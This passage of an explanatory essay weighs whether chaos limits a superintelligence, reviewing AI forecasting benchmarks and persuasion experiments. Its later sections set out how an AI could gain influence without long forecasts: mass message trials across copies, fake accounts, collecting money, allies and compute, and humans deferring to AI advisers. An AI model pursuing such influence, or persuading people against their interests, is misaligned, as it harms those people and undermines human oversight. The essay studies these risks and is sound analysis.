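| Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

The average head of a large company scores higher than only about 80% of men on tests of how quickly people process information, yet earns three times as much as a doctor. Barak and Edelman reason that if this ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

Heninger and Johnson want to defend a similar conclusion but find this version too strong. In their essay for AI Impacts, they reply that finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable business, and knowing when to use them, is itself hard. They argue that chaos lowers the benefit of each increase in intelligence without making the job easy. If companies also want charisma, and few candidates have both charisma and high intelligence, executives could score below doctors on intelligence even though it helps them do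 their jobs. They doubt that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that chaos does not make unpredictable.

The table doesn't clearly fit the theory either. Scores rise with the size of the company, though running a large company presumably means planning further ahead for more people. Medical schools select for academic ability, which voters mostly don't. Differences among Swedish men are also a poor guide to what an agent far outside the human range could do. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy with a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists.

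### AI forecasters and superforecasters

Political forecasting is a more direct test, and the results have changed quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially people working in teams with simple automated tools. They think most of the remaining error is due to chance.

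Forecasting skill is usually measured against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The ForecastBench test compares them with AI systems on two kinds of questions, according to Epoch AI. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. A program generates the others from databases of conflicts, economic figures and share prices. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

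The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101 in an early round of ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. Its later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extrapolated the trend and projected parity in November 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems' scores were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'.

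Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, disputes the comparison. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024 and under severe time pressure, while the AI systems answered different questions later. The institute has to adjust for difficulty to compare them.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems compete directly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. The four best individual forecasters were still human. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in another Metaculus contest in summer 2026, bots held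 five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people, and he now works with an AI forecasting company.

So far, these results are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But a tie would be expected either if people were already near the ceiling or if a steadily improving system were just passing them. The Brier score can't distinguish the two possibilities, because it depends on how uncertain the events are. If every event on a list really had a 91% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster would answer 91% each time and still score about 0.082. The same score would leave a lot of room for improvement on a list of events that a better-informed forecaster could predict with certainty.

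There is some evidence that forecasting accuracy has a ceiling near that of market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price for its market questions, and *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether anyone had improved on it. None of the 527 human and machine forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 had reliably beaten the price. But *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes meeting the founder of a forecasting company who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him. Founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it, but if such profits continue, market prices are not the ceiling. The next year or two of scores should be better evidence than any argument from chaos, because a real ceiling would make the scores level off.

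Planners most need to know what would happen if they took one action instead of another, and even a perfect record on these questions would not cover such conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists them among the things AI has yet to prove it can do. They are hard to score because only one of the alternatives ever happens.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They object that in many tests of persuasion, participants have almost nothing to lose by being persuaded. In one test, people only had to state a belief. In another, they gave a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, and compare the task to talking a dog out of a bone.

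An experiment published in 2025 comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader argued by text chat for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The persuader was either the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding. People chose the AI's answer 67.5% of the time and the human's 59.9%. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, the AI lowered people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the human by about 8, so people who faced the AI lost more money.

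Other experiments from 2025 measured changes of opinion:

| Researchers | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 people debated GPT-4 or another person | With personal details about its opponent, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner; without them it did about as well as people |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 19 models, 707 political issues, nearly 77,000 people in Britain | The most persuasive version moved opinions by about 16 points out of 100 |
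| Lin and colleagues | Chats about candidates before real elections | Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points out of 100 towards Harris; opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 |

AI was therefore already more persuasive than ordinary people in some short conversations, and the models in these experiments were much weaker than those of late 2026. But Schoenegger's human persuaders were not trained negotiators, and losing a quiz bonus is a small sacrifice, so the results neither confirm nor refute the prediction about trained people and serious stakes. They are evidence against the idea that unpredictable brains make people hard to influence, because the models persuaded people without emulating anyone and often with little personal information.

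Hackenburg's team also found that training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Larger models and personal tailoring added less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The best technique seems to be supplying a great many claims, which needs no deep insight into the listener, and this gives the sceptics some support.

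Small effects can still matter in politics. If a campaign persuaded 2% of all voters to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by four percentage points, enough to reverse many elections. But the researchers paid people to have these conversations, while a real campaign has to get voters' attention first. Its opponents can also use the same models.

### Influence without a long forecast

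A forecaster can only guess who will win an election ten years away. But someone who wants a friendly government in ten years can act, watch what happens and make corrections throughout that time, as a controller does with a chaotic ribbon.

Martin and colleagues excluded forecasts made after a process has begun, which they call peeking, although these are generally much more accurate. After a film's opening weekend, for example, a studio can make a good estimate of total ticket sales and change its advertising. A political campaigner can also test messages and respond to the results. Suppose each message has a 5% chance of spreading widely, and nobody can tell in advance which will. If the chances are independent, fifty messages give a 92% chance that at least one spreads, and the campaigner can then spend all the money on promoting that one. An AI could run such trials on an enormous scale,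 because each of its copies could hold its own conversation and report what worked.

Money, allies and computing power are useful in almost any future, so an agent can collect them without predicting, for example, who will win the next election. It can also make its surroundings more predictable. Heninger and Johnson suggest that any planner has a reason to reduce chaos, and AI Impacts gives the example of traffic engineers, who design roads to keep cars flowing smoothly. Contracts and timetables similarly make people more predictable.

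These methods depend on feedback, which in society is often slow. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that learning about subjects such as economic policy requires experiments on people and organisations, and that societies probably won't let those experiments multiply quickly. If a policy takes five years to show results, an agent gets four corrections in twenty years, whereas Ditto's team could correct their ribbon almost once a second. The agent also can't rerun the country's history without the policy to find out what the policy changed. Feedback on persuasion is much quicker, since a user's replies to a chatbot show within minutes whether an argument worked. An AI may therefore have a large advantage in conversation but only a small one in constitutional reform.

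People also react to attempts to influence them. AI Impacts describes markets as anti-inductive, meaning that once traders discover a pattern, they exploit it until it disappears. Voters can similarly learn to distrust a style of argument. Messages from fifty fake accounts are not independent attempts if a platform that discovers one account then bans the other forty-nine. Copies of one AI also share its weaknesses, so an opponent who learns to recognise one copy can recognise the others.

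The opponents would have AI too. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and expect the AI-run firm to have little or no advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working without it. Chess is evidence against this view. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program beat programs playing alone, but the programs later became so strong that the person had nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other kinds of work.

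A chief executive, unlike a chess player, has authority over other people, who may refuse to follow a plan they don't understand. That would slow the all-AI firm. But if the human executive's AI advisers are nearly always right, the executive will learn to follow them, and AI will then be making the decisions in both firms. Barak and Edelman would address this by using advisers that have only short-term goals and whose work people can check. Whether a firm with such advisers could keep up with the all-AI firm depends on how much greater intelligence improves long-range planning, and nobody has yet tested the two kinds of firm against each other.
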